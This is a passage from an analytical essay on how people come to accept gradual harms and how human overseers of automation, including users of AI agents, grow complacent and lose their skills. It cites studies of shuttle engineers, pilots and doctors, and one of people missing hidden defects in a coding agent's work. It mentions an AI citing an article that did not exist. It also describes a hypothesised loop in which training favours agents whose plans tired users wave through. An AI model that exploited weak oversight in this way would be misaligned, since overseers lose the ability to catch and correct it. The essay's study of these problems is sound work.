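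4. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot between the rings, which meant that gas had got past the first one. Some of them suspected the cold. Reviewers accepted the result because the second ring had held.
5. That April, gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the second. NASA formally barred further launches until someone dealt with the problem, and then waived the bar for each flight while Thiokol worked on a new design.
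6. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the seals on that coldest flight. NASA's managers answered that no such limit existed, and that gas had got past a ring on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The next morning a joint failed, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

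Vaughan concluded from the files that managers mostly followed the rules, although many people had assumed they knowingly broke them under pressure to keep to a timetable. At each review, reviewers asked whether the latest damage was much worse than what had been accepted at the previous one, and it seldom was. Nobody at NASA would have agreed in 1977 to fly with gas burning through the seals, but they never had to decide that question at a single meeting because the damage they accepted increased gradually.

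The official standard had changed through decisions that people wrote down and signed. Shifting baselines do not explain this, because many of the same engineers took part for years and the original standard was in the files. The engineers were also still concerned, since they were designing a replacement joint. On the last evening, they noticed the danger and contested the launch, but their managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe. Years earlier, they would have had to prove that it was safe.

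NASA had some reason to be confident after 24 successful flights, but it was too confident. Even if every launch had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The earlier flights were also weak evidence of how the shuttle would perform on a much colder morning.

One case cannot show how common this process is, and Vaughan chose hers because it ended in a disaster. Engineers everywhere accept small departures from a design, and many of these are harmless or show that the original rule was too strict. The *Columbia* accident in 2003 gave her account some support. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. Then a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. The official investigators drew on Vaughan's work and found much the same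 pattern, but this case involved the same agency and also ended in disaster. To learn how often normalization leads to harm, researchers would have to follow many organisations from the first breach they accept, including those where nothing goes wrong.

### A decline that nobody objects to

The geographer Jared Diamond used the term "creeping normality" in *Collapse* (2005) for a slow decline that people miss because ordinary ups and downs hide it. The arithmetic below uses hypothetical numbers to show how such a decline could continue for decades without protest.

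Suppose that living conditions score a steady 100 and then begin to fall by 1 point a year. People object when conditions are at least 10 points below the average of the past five years. From year 5 onwards, that average is always 3 points above the present score, because the five years it covers are on average three years in the past. The gap is smaller before then, so people never object.

| Year | Conditions | Average of the past five years | Gap from that average | Gap from a written record of 100 |
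|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 98 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 93 | 3 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 83 | 3 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 53 | 3 | 50 |

Nobody objects even in year 50, when conditions are half as good as they were at the start. If people instead compare present conditions with a written record of the original ones, they object in year 10.

As a general rule, the gap equals the yearly fall multiplied by the average age of the memories. Even without a record, people in the example would object if conditions fell by more than 3⅓ points a year, or if they judged by the past 19 years instead of the past five. The rule also helps explain a forecast by Moore and colleagues. The reference point they use for people's expectations is less than about five years old on average, so even if the climate warmed by 5°C in a century, each year would seem at most a quarter of a degree warmer than expected. Ordinary variation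 easily hides a difference that small. In their high-emissions projections, about one year in four would feel cooler than people expected.

If people come to want less, as in adaptive preference, the fall they will tolerate grows from 10 points to 15 or 20, and they take longer to object even when they have the written record. If officials revise the record each time conditions slip, as NASA's reviewers in effect did in the normalization of deviance, it no longer shows the starting level. Among other things, the example leaves out that people compare themselves with their neighbours as well as with the past, that their expectations sometimes rise, and that hungry people object to hunger whatever they are used to.

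Unlike a slow decline, a sudden fall provokes objections at first. Suppose conditions have slipped to 81 by year 19 and then drop 15 points, to 66. The average of the past five years is 83, which is 17 points higher, so people object immediately. But if nobody acts and the slow decline resumes, the average soon includes the bad years, and the gap between it and current conditions shrinks to about 14 points in year 21 and 11 in year 22. In year 23 the gap is less than 9 and the objections stop, although conditions have by then fallen to 63.

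## Whether later acceptance shows loss or moral learning

In the worked example, people are clearly wrong to stop objecting, because the score for their conditions has fallen from 100 to 63. Real societies have no such score. When people accept something their grandparents would have refused, they may have forgotten what they lost, or they may have understood something their grandparents had not. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people in 1958, 4% approved. In 2021, 94% did. Most people would see this change as moral learning rather than as a society getting used to poor conditions.

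The main objection to the acceptance argument generalises from such cases:

1. Earlier generations would have rejected many present conditions.
2. They would also have rejected changes that nearly everyone now considers good, such as votes for women.
3. Their disapproval is therefore poor evidence that a change was a loss.
4. People who come to accept a change may have learned something, so their acceptance is no sign of a loss either.

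Neither our ancestors' horror at a change nor our acceptance of it is enough to show whether the change was a loss or moral learning. If people in 1850 judged by the values they grew up with, so do people today, and being born later doesn't make anyone's values more accurate. To decide whether a particular change was a loss, we need evidence about the change itself and about how people came to accept it.

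### Critics who were right about the effects

In "The Doomers Were Right" (2025), the essayist Algon argues that many critics who warned about books, looms and television predicted the effects correctly. In Algon's view, their warnings look silly now because later people valued the results differently. Algon is replying to a common objection to warnings about new technology, which is that people warned about these earlier technologies too.

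History gives some support to the view that later acceptance shows loss. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Most educated people today cannot recite a long poem, and most do not mind. Britain's cotton industry had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 but only a few thousand by the 1860s, much as the weavers had feared. In the 1970s, the Canadian psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams studied a town in British Columbia before and after it first received television, and found that residents were taking part in fewer community activities two years after broadcasts began.

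Readers mostly chose books for themselves and got something in return for what they forgot, whereas the weavers lost their living while other people got the cheap cloth. Later generations are content with both changes, but that is little evidence of whether the weavers had a fair complaint.

Correct warnings are also easy to find if one ignores the wrong ones. In the 1980s, for example, some American parents feared that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism, and it did not. To learn how often critics are right, one would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, and Algon did not collect the examples that way.

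Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the opposite selection, listing a century of failed predictions that technology would destroy civilisation through bombers, radioactive fallout, overpopulation or pollution. In 1932, for example, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because a society can survive and still lose what a critic cared about. The pollution example also fits Palladium's case poorly, because a warning may look mistaken after people act on it, and the magazine itself reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology in the 1970s.

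### Drift and traps

The discussion of Algon's essay turned to value drift, the gradual change in what people care about from one generation to the next. Many people think past moral changes were mostly improvements, but they are judging by values that those changes produced. The same process will presumably give their descendants values that they would find appalling and their descendants will approve of. Many early Americans, for instance, might have thought that the loss of Christian faith outweighed every material gain since. Hardly anyone welcomes drift in every direction. Conservatives want to keep present values or restore older ones, and reformers want other people's values to move towards their own.

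Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. Deaths and births could explain a rise that fast only if nearly everyone who died had been opposed and nearly every new adult was in favour, so many people must have changed their minds. Some participants' view that values change mainly because older people die is therefore too simple. People who have changed their minds remember their earlier view and can say why they gave it up.

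People also dislike some technologies they grew up with, such as nuclear weapons. This suggests distinguishing a future that its inhabitants endorse, even if their ancestors would have hated it, from a trap, which its inhabitants dislike but cannot leave on their own. Suppose most people come to spend their evenings with AI companions. If they know what friendship used to be like and still prefer the companions, they disagree with us about what is valuable. They are in a trap if they would rather see friends but every possible friend is at home with a companion.

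A trap is a loss of control by the definition used so far, because people cannot reach a goal they still hold. Their current goals are enough to establish this, whatever earlier generations wanted. The acceptance argument mostly concerns people who no longer mind, but outsiders can easily mistake a trap for contentment because people keep using the product in both cases.

### Paying to stay and paying to leave

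Economists commonly take people's use of a product as a sign that they benefit from it, since they could stop if it made them worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), which studied American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer for a randomly chosen student, who could take part only if the offer exceeded the amount they had asked for, so students had no reason to exaggerate.

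The researchers then asked what a student would need in order to leave if all other participating students at the same university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked each student to choose between changing nothing and having every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
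| Average payment needed when others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The framework behind the experiment explains how the same person can want money to leave and also be willing to pay for a shutdown. Set the value of a world without the app at zero. Then:

value of having an account = value of using the app in a world where others use it − value of being left out of that world

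For the average TikTok user, this gives 55 = −24 − (−79). A student who was the only one without TikTok would be $79 worse off than in a world without the app. Opening an account recovers $55 of that, so joining makes sense, but the student is still $24 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. The figures are rough, because a shutdown among participating students would not remove TikTok from the rest of their lives.

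The apps also made people who stayed off them worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something for a shutdown. Among users who wanted an app gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram. Only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without map apps, so they were not simply hostile to phones or technology companies.

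The experiment is weaker evidence about students in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers promised to carry out a campus shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. In the TikTok study, 60% of users would pay for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without the app. Some of them may have wanted a temporary, shared break from TikTok rather than a permanent end to it.

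Even so, the experiment shows that using a technology doesn't imply endorsing it. A company could truthfully report that nine in ten of these users valued their accounts, even though around half of them would have paid to get rid of the platform altogether.

### Standards that rise

People's standards rise as well as fall, so we cannot discount everything they come to accept. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end at first, but after 200 dots the researchers reduced this share in stages to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a constant mixture did not change.

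The shift still occurred when people were warned that blue dots would become rare, told to be consistent, or offered $10 for being among the five most consistent. The same pattern appeared when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. In another study, participants played members of an ethics committee and read 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the doubtful ones.

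Levari and colleagues also ran the dot study in reverse. For some of the 22 students in this version, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and these students stopped calling some of the in-between dots blue. The acceptance argument describes a similar change, in which people stop counting the milder cases of a problem once it is common. But the researchers tested this direction only with dots, so the experiments support the acceptance argument less well than they support the widening of moral concepts.

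The researchers take no side on whether wider concepts are better. They write that a shopper should call speckled bananas ripe when yellow ones run out, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the shift with colours. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks partners for replications, records a failed attempt with online participants. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, found no clear shift when 201 women judged pictures of bodies as thin bodies became more common. Its researchers think they showed too few borderline pictures to detect one.

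### One mechanism, two directions

A simple theory explains why standards move both ways. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed. People judge a case partly by where it lies between the mildest and the most extreme cases they have recently met, and partly by how many of those cases it exceeds. Giving the two parts equal weight, the rule is:

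judgment = ½ × (position between mildest and worst) + ½ × (share of recent cases that are milder)

Suppose that incidents of some kind range from 0 (harmless) to 10 (grave), and people call an incident serious when their judgment is above 0.5. Take one incident that scores 5:

| Recent incidents | Position in the range | Share that are milder | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, on the border |
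| Mostly mild | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7, serious |
| Mostly grave | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3, not serious |

People judge the same incident more harshly when the others are mild and more leniently when the others are grave. The theory also predicts that the shift shrinks or disappears if blue dots become rare but the few that remain are bluer than before, which Levari confirmed in 2022. In the example, if the occasional grave incident scored 25 instead of 10, the judged incident's position in the range would fall to 0.2 and its judgment from 0.7 to 0.55.

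This is a problem both for the view that later acceptance shows loss and for the view that it shows moral learning. A society with rising standards may be learning, or it may only be comparing the present with better recent conditions, and we can't tell which from the rising standards alone. People will tend to underrate improvements, and they will also tend to underrate declines, as with the moving reference points in the previous section.

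The theory doesn't explain everything. Albrecht and Spektor point out that people seem to shift their judgments of women's body size in this way but not of men's, and that nobody knows whether the shifts last.

Feedback can reverse the drift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) told people after every dot whether they had answered correctly. As blue dots became rare, these people called fewer in-between dots blue, the opposite of the earlier result. Similarly, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in luggage, may go from missing 10% of targets to missing 30% or 40% as targets become rare. Nobody marks a society's moral judgments right or wrong one by one, so the original experiment is probably a better guide to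 those judgments.

### Common practices that people came to reject

By this theory, people should find it hardest to object to a harm when it is common. Yet reformers attacked child labour in Britain when children were working in mills and mines all over the country. In 1832, a parliamentary committee heard from Elizabeth Bentley, a 23-year-old who had started work in a Leeds flax mill at six. The next year, Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors. Even so, more than a third of boys aged 10 to 14 in England and Wales still had jobs in 1851, and nearly a fifth did in 1911.

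It's hard to say how much of the move away from child labour was moral learning. Wages rose, machines took over some of the work that children had done, and schooling became compulsory, so child labour also became easier to give up. But those changes don't explain why the campaign began when it did, or why it relied on witnesses like Bentley, who told people with power what the work was like.

The learning is easier to identify in the case of smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer. By the early 2020s, about 11% did. People had learned a fact their parents had not known, and it gave them a reason to object to something they saw every day.

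Publicity may help people condemn common harms. National Affairs summarises research, with 3,939 participants, on a theory that hearing repeatedly about a company's wrongdoing can make people more lenient by dulling their emotional response, but can also make them harsher when reports from several sources signal that many others disapprove. If the theory is right, the acceptance argument depends partly on whether people only encounter a harm in daily life or also hear others object to it.

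### When acceptance counts

These cases suggest four questions to ask before treating acceptance as evidence that a change was good:

1. Do the people who accept the change know what conditions were like before?
2. Have some of them lived both ways, and do they still prefer the present?
3. Could they go back, alone or together, at a cost they could bear?
4. Do the people who bear the costs accept the change, or only those who gain from it?

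Questions such as whether people could easily go back to life without a technology are a practical substitute for asking what a whole population would want if it learned what had once been possible. If the answer is no, people's acceptance is weaker evidence of moral learning, but this doesn't prove a loss. For example, people couldn't easily go back to cities without sewers, and they shouldn't want to.

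Smokers' later acceptance of Ireland's ban on smoking in pubs, which began in March 2004, seems to reflect learning more than loss. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again about a year later. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%. These smokers had experienced pubs both with and without smoke, and they bore much of the ban's burden themselves. They could not reverse the ban on their own, but voters could have pressed Parliament to repeal it. Some smokers had probably just adapted, although they had also been able to check whether the ban spoiled an evening out as much as they expected. Their acceptance was partial, since more than half still did not support the ban.

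The students' use of Instagram is very weak evidence about whether its arrival was good for them. The app appeared in 2010, when a typical participant was about eight, so although the students could read about life before it, none of them had known adult social life without it. A student who left alone would miss out, and the students had no way to leave together. Many who stayed off the app would also have paid to end it.

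A trial can supply some of the missing experience. In 2018, economists paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks, and afterwards these people used it about a fifth less than others did. But their friends had stayed on Facebook throughout, so the trial did not show them what life would be like if their friends were off it too.

The questions about experience and going back share a weakness, since people tend to prefer what they already have. If people who use a technology would not give it up, and people who live without it would not adopt it, both groups may simply be attached to what they know. The choices of people who have lived both with and without the technology are more informative if most of them prefer the same option, whichever they started with.

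Once the people harmed by a technology are dead, we can no longer ask them whether it was worth it. The handloom weavers cannot say whether cheap cloth justified their losses, and most of the people who can answer now benefited from it. Written testimony such as Bentley's helps, but it exists only if someone asked for it at the time.

When nobody alive remembers the alternative, only the question about knowledge remains fully usable. No literate adult can find out what it was like to have the memory of someone who never learned to read. People can still study communities that took a different path, but these differ in many other ways. They can also look at records, such as the warning against writing that survived because Plato wrote it down, but whoever wrote the records may have belonged to the side that won.

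## Human supervisors who stop checking and lose their skills

Later generations can learn from written records that people once did a job themselves, but they can't acquire the skill that way. This is a problem for human control because most plans for controlling a machine rely on a person to watch it and take over when it fails. Psychologists have studied such people since the 1940s and have found two common problems. People check a machine less once it has usually been right, so they miss mistakes they could have recognised. Psychologists call this automation complacency. People also lose abilities they no longer practise, which is called deskilling, and may then fail to recognise a mistake even when they look at it.

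### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the operators of automated factories and power stations. Engineers automate a plant because they think people are slow and make mistakes. They then leave those same people to do whatever the engineers could not work out how to automate, and to take over in an emergency. Her central argument runs:

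1. Operators keep a skill only by using it, and automation takes away most of their chances to use it.
2. They also need to know what the plant has been doing, and somebody who has not been running it takes time to find out.
3. They take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
4. The more reliable the machine, the less often they practise, and the worse prepared they are when it fails.

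Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had found in the 1940s that even motivated people get worse at spotting rare signals within about half an hour. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators can hardly use their own judgment to check its decisions.

The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that they were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. A company could therefore automate, see its staff handle every emergency well for twenty years, and find out only after they retire that no one else has the skills to take over.

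Automation can make a plant safer even if its operators become worse at catching failures. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 runs and a practised operator catches nine failures in ten. An accident then happens once in 10,000 runs. If a better machine fails once in 100,000 runs and its unpractised operator catches only three failures in ten, an accident happens about once in 143,000 runs. People are much safer with the better machine, but less able to run the plant their own way if they ever want to.

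### Complacency in experts

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In one of them, from 1993, Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers in a simple flight simulation steer, manage the fuel and monitor an automatic system that normally corrected engine faults. The volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between more and less reliable periods.

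Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither practice nor warnings reliably remove it. It appears mainly when people have other work competing for their attention, as they do in nearly every real job. They check less often without anyone approving a lower standard, whereas NASA's reviewers did approve one in the normalization of deviance.

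Checking less is sometimes sensible, because someone with three tasks should spend less time on the one that seldom goes wrong. Few experimenters have worked out how often people should check, given the risk, and shown that they check less than that, which would be necessary to show that people are at fault.

### Laws that require an overseer

Lawmakers have made human oversight a standard safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on government algorithms. The policies assume that officials can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green found little evidence for this and much against it, since people in experiments often follow bad advice and sometimes override good advice. He thinks such rules can do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, reassure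 the public that an official approves every decision, and later blame that official.

This is a good reason not to rely on oversight alone, but oversight is still worth having. An official who catches one mistake in five still helps, as long as nobody relies on that official to catch the other four. The managers who turned down Mary Louis had no way to override her score, and a law requiring an override would at least have let them read her references.

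Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or that banks use to judge borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

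Much of Article 14 is sound, but the evidence is against its clause on over-reliance, because people who know about complacency still become complacent. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could probably comply without ever finding out whether its overseers catch any.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation gave most high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, and others until August 2028. The European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the European Union has only postponed the problem. Green argues nearly the opposite, that such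 requirements are too easy to meet on paper. Both could be right if companies spend a lot of money on oversight that doesn't work.

### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files and running code. Its user is usually also its overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to these users and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument goes as follows:

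1. An agent produces plans, actions and requests for approval faster than its user can review them.
2. Users respond by approving out of habit and by judging from surface signs, such as fluent writing or code that passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, users practise the underlying skill less and lose track of what is happening.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. A tired user's approval counts as much as a careful one, so training may favour agents whose plans are easy to wave through.
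5. Oversight will therefore get worse as agents improve, unless developers and employers deliberately support the people doing it.

Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but some of the evidence offered for lasting harm is weak. It includes users' own reports and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

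Others think that better explanations and records of what the agent did would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that reading an explanation takes attention, that explanations can be wrong, and that a good display doesn't help someone at the end of a long shift.

The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI will not need human supervisors. Defenders of human oversight reply that nobody has shown this, and that developers often align systems using ratings from users who prefer agreeable and confident answers. People would also need to check whether a system was aligned, which is itself a form of oversight.

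The fourth step has the least support. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and report no experiment in which it occurred. The evidence for the second step is better.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. Users checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. One described reaching the point of thinking, "Okay, I can offload this." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Several answered "yes" or "no", or told the agent to fix whatever had failed, without thinking about the content. Some knew they weren't checking carefully, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised this only afterwards, for example when an AI cited an article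 that did not exist. One said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty.

The interviewers asked for examples of poor checking, so the answers can't show how common it is. Users also can't describe lapses they never discovered. The researchers therefore gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it contained a defect that made an automatic test fail, or one that the test did not detect. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

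They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Hardly anyone had skipped checking altogether:

| What the participant did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
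| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Visible failures also helped, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so the fading may be due to chance. Some defects were also easier to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending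 on the task. Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask anyone to review a human colleague's code, so people might have missed just as much there.

### The school in Minab

The AI Act does not cover military systems, where failed oversight can do the most harm. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

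People disagree about the cause. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

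These accounts are partly compatible. A person may have made the final decision and still relied too heavily on what the system displayed. The software may also have worked as designed but used outdated information. Militaries made that kind of mistake before they had such systems. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building, and the databases that should have caught the error were out of date.

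The pace is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that oversight failed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a single team approved them all, it could not have checked much, but 20 teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each target. To judge whether oversight failed, investigators would need to know who reviewed the school, for how long, what they saw, and how often reviewers rejected targets.

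### Code that still needs a person

Some supervisors are still actively involved in the work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Engineers who redirect an agent several times a day are in a better position than Bainbridge's operators, who might wait months for something to do.

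The figure measures how often people take part, but not how well they check. The participants in the programming experiment took part in every task and still missed most of the hidden defects. A single figure also can't show whether the share is falling. Many of DeepMind's engineers learned to program before coding agents existed, so they resemble the first operators of an automated plant, who learned their skills by doing the work by hand.

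### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested which flying skills last. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off its automatic systems one after another. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Even so, the group's ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact.

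The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged where a pilot who can't land must abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one completed the navigation exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments. When an altimeter began to lag, all the pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to diagnose it, and a supervisor needs to do both.

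In a study of 16 pilots, those who more often reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their minds wander. But it could also be that pilots who are weaker at navigation find it harder to follow the computer. All 16 had learned to navigate without the computer, so they had probably lost some ability. The study can't show how much, because nobody had tested them before they came to rely on automation.

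### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how 19 experienced doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. This relative fall of about a fifth remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex.

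Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less attentive without them. This is less certain because the doctors also found adenomas in fewer patients when they used AI in the later period (25.3%) than they had on their own before (28.4%). The researchers conclude that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because those trials compared it with doctors who had already got worse. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine nearly twice as many other patients from their waiting lists. A change in the patients or a heavier workload could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also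 warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such evidence. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before they had the system and in 30.0% after they stopped using it.

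The trials' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would make it closer to complacency than to deskilling, because the doctors would not have forgotten how to look. But AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

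### Students who practised with GPT-4

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only their books and notes. A second group could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, through an ordinary chat window. A third group had a tutor version that used hints from teachers and avoided giving away answers.

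During practice, students with the ordinary version solved 48% more problems than those without AI, and students with the tutor version solved 127% more. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those who had practiced without it.

This is stronger evidence than the Polish study because the researchers assigned the groups at random. Both versions used the same model, so the harm depended on the design. But these students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, which may matter more in the long run. A doctor who becomes careless can become careful again, whereas a student who never learns algebra has no earlier skill to recover. The tutor only prevented the harm, though, and the large advantage it gave students during practice sessions had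 vanished by the exam.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to describe all this with a pair of equations. The first says how fast a person's skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence) |
| t | Time, so dH/dt is the rate at which skill rises or falls |
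| D | Delegation, the share of tasks given to the machine, from 0 to 1 |
| α | How fast people learn from practice |
| β | How fast they forget what they don't practise |
| ε | A small number that lets somebody with no skill begin to learn |

The term before the minus sign represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D, and with their existing skill, but slows as they approach full competence. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which grows with delegation.

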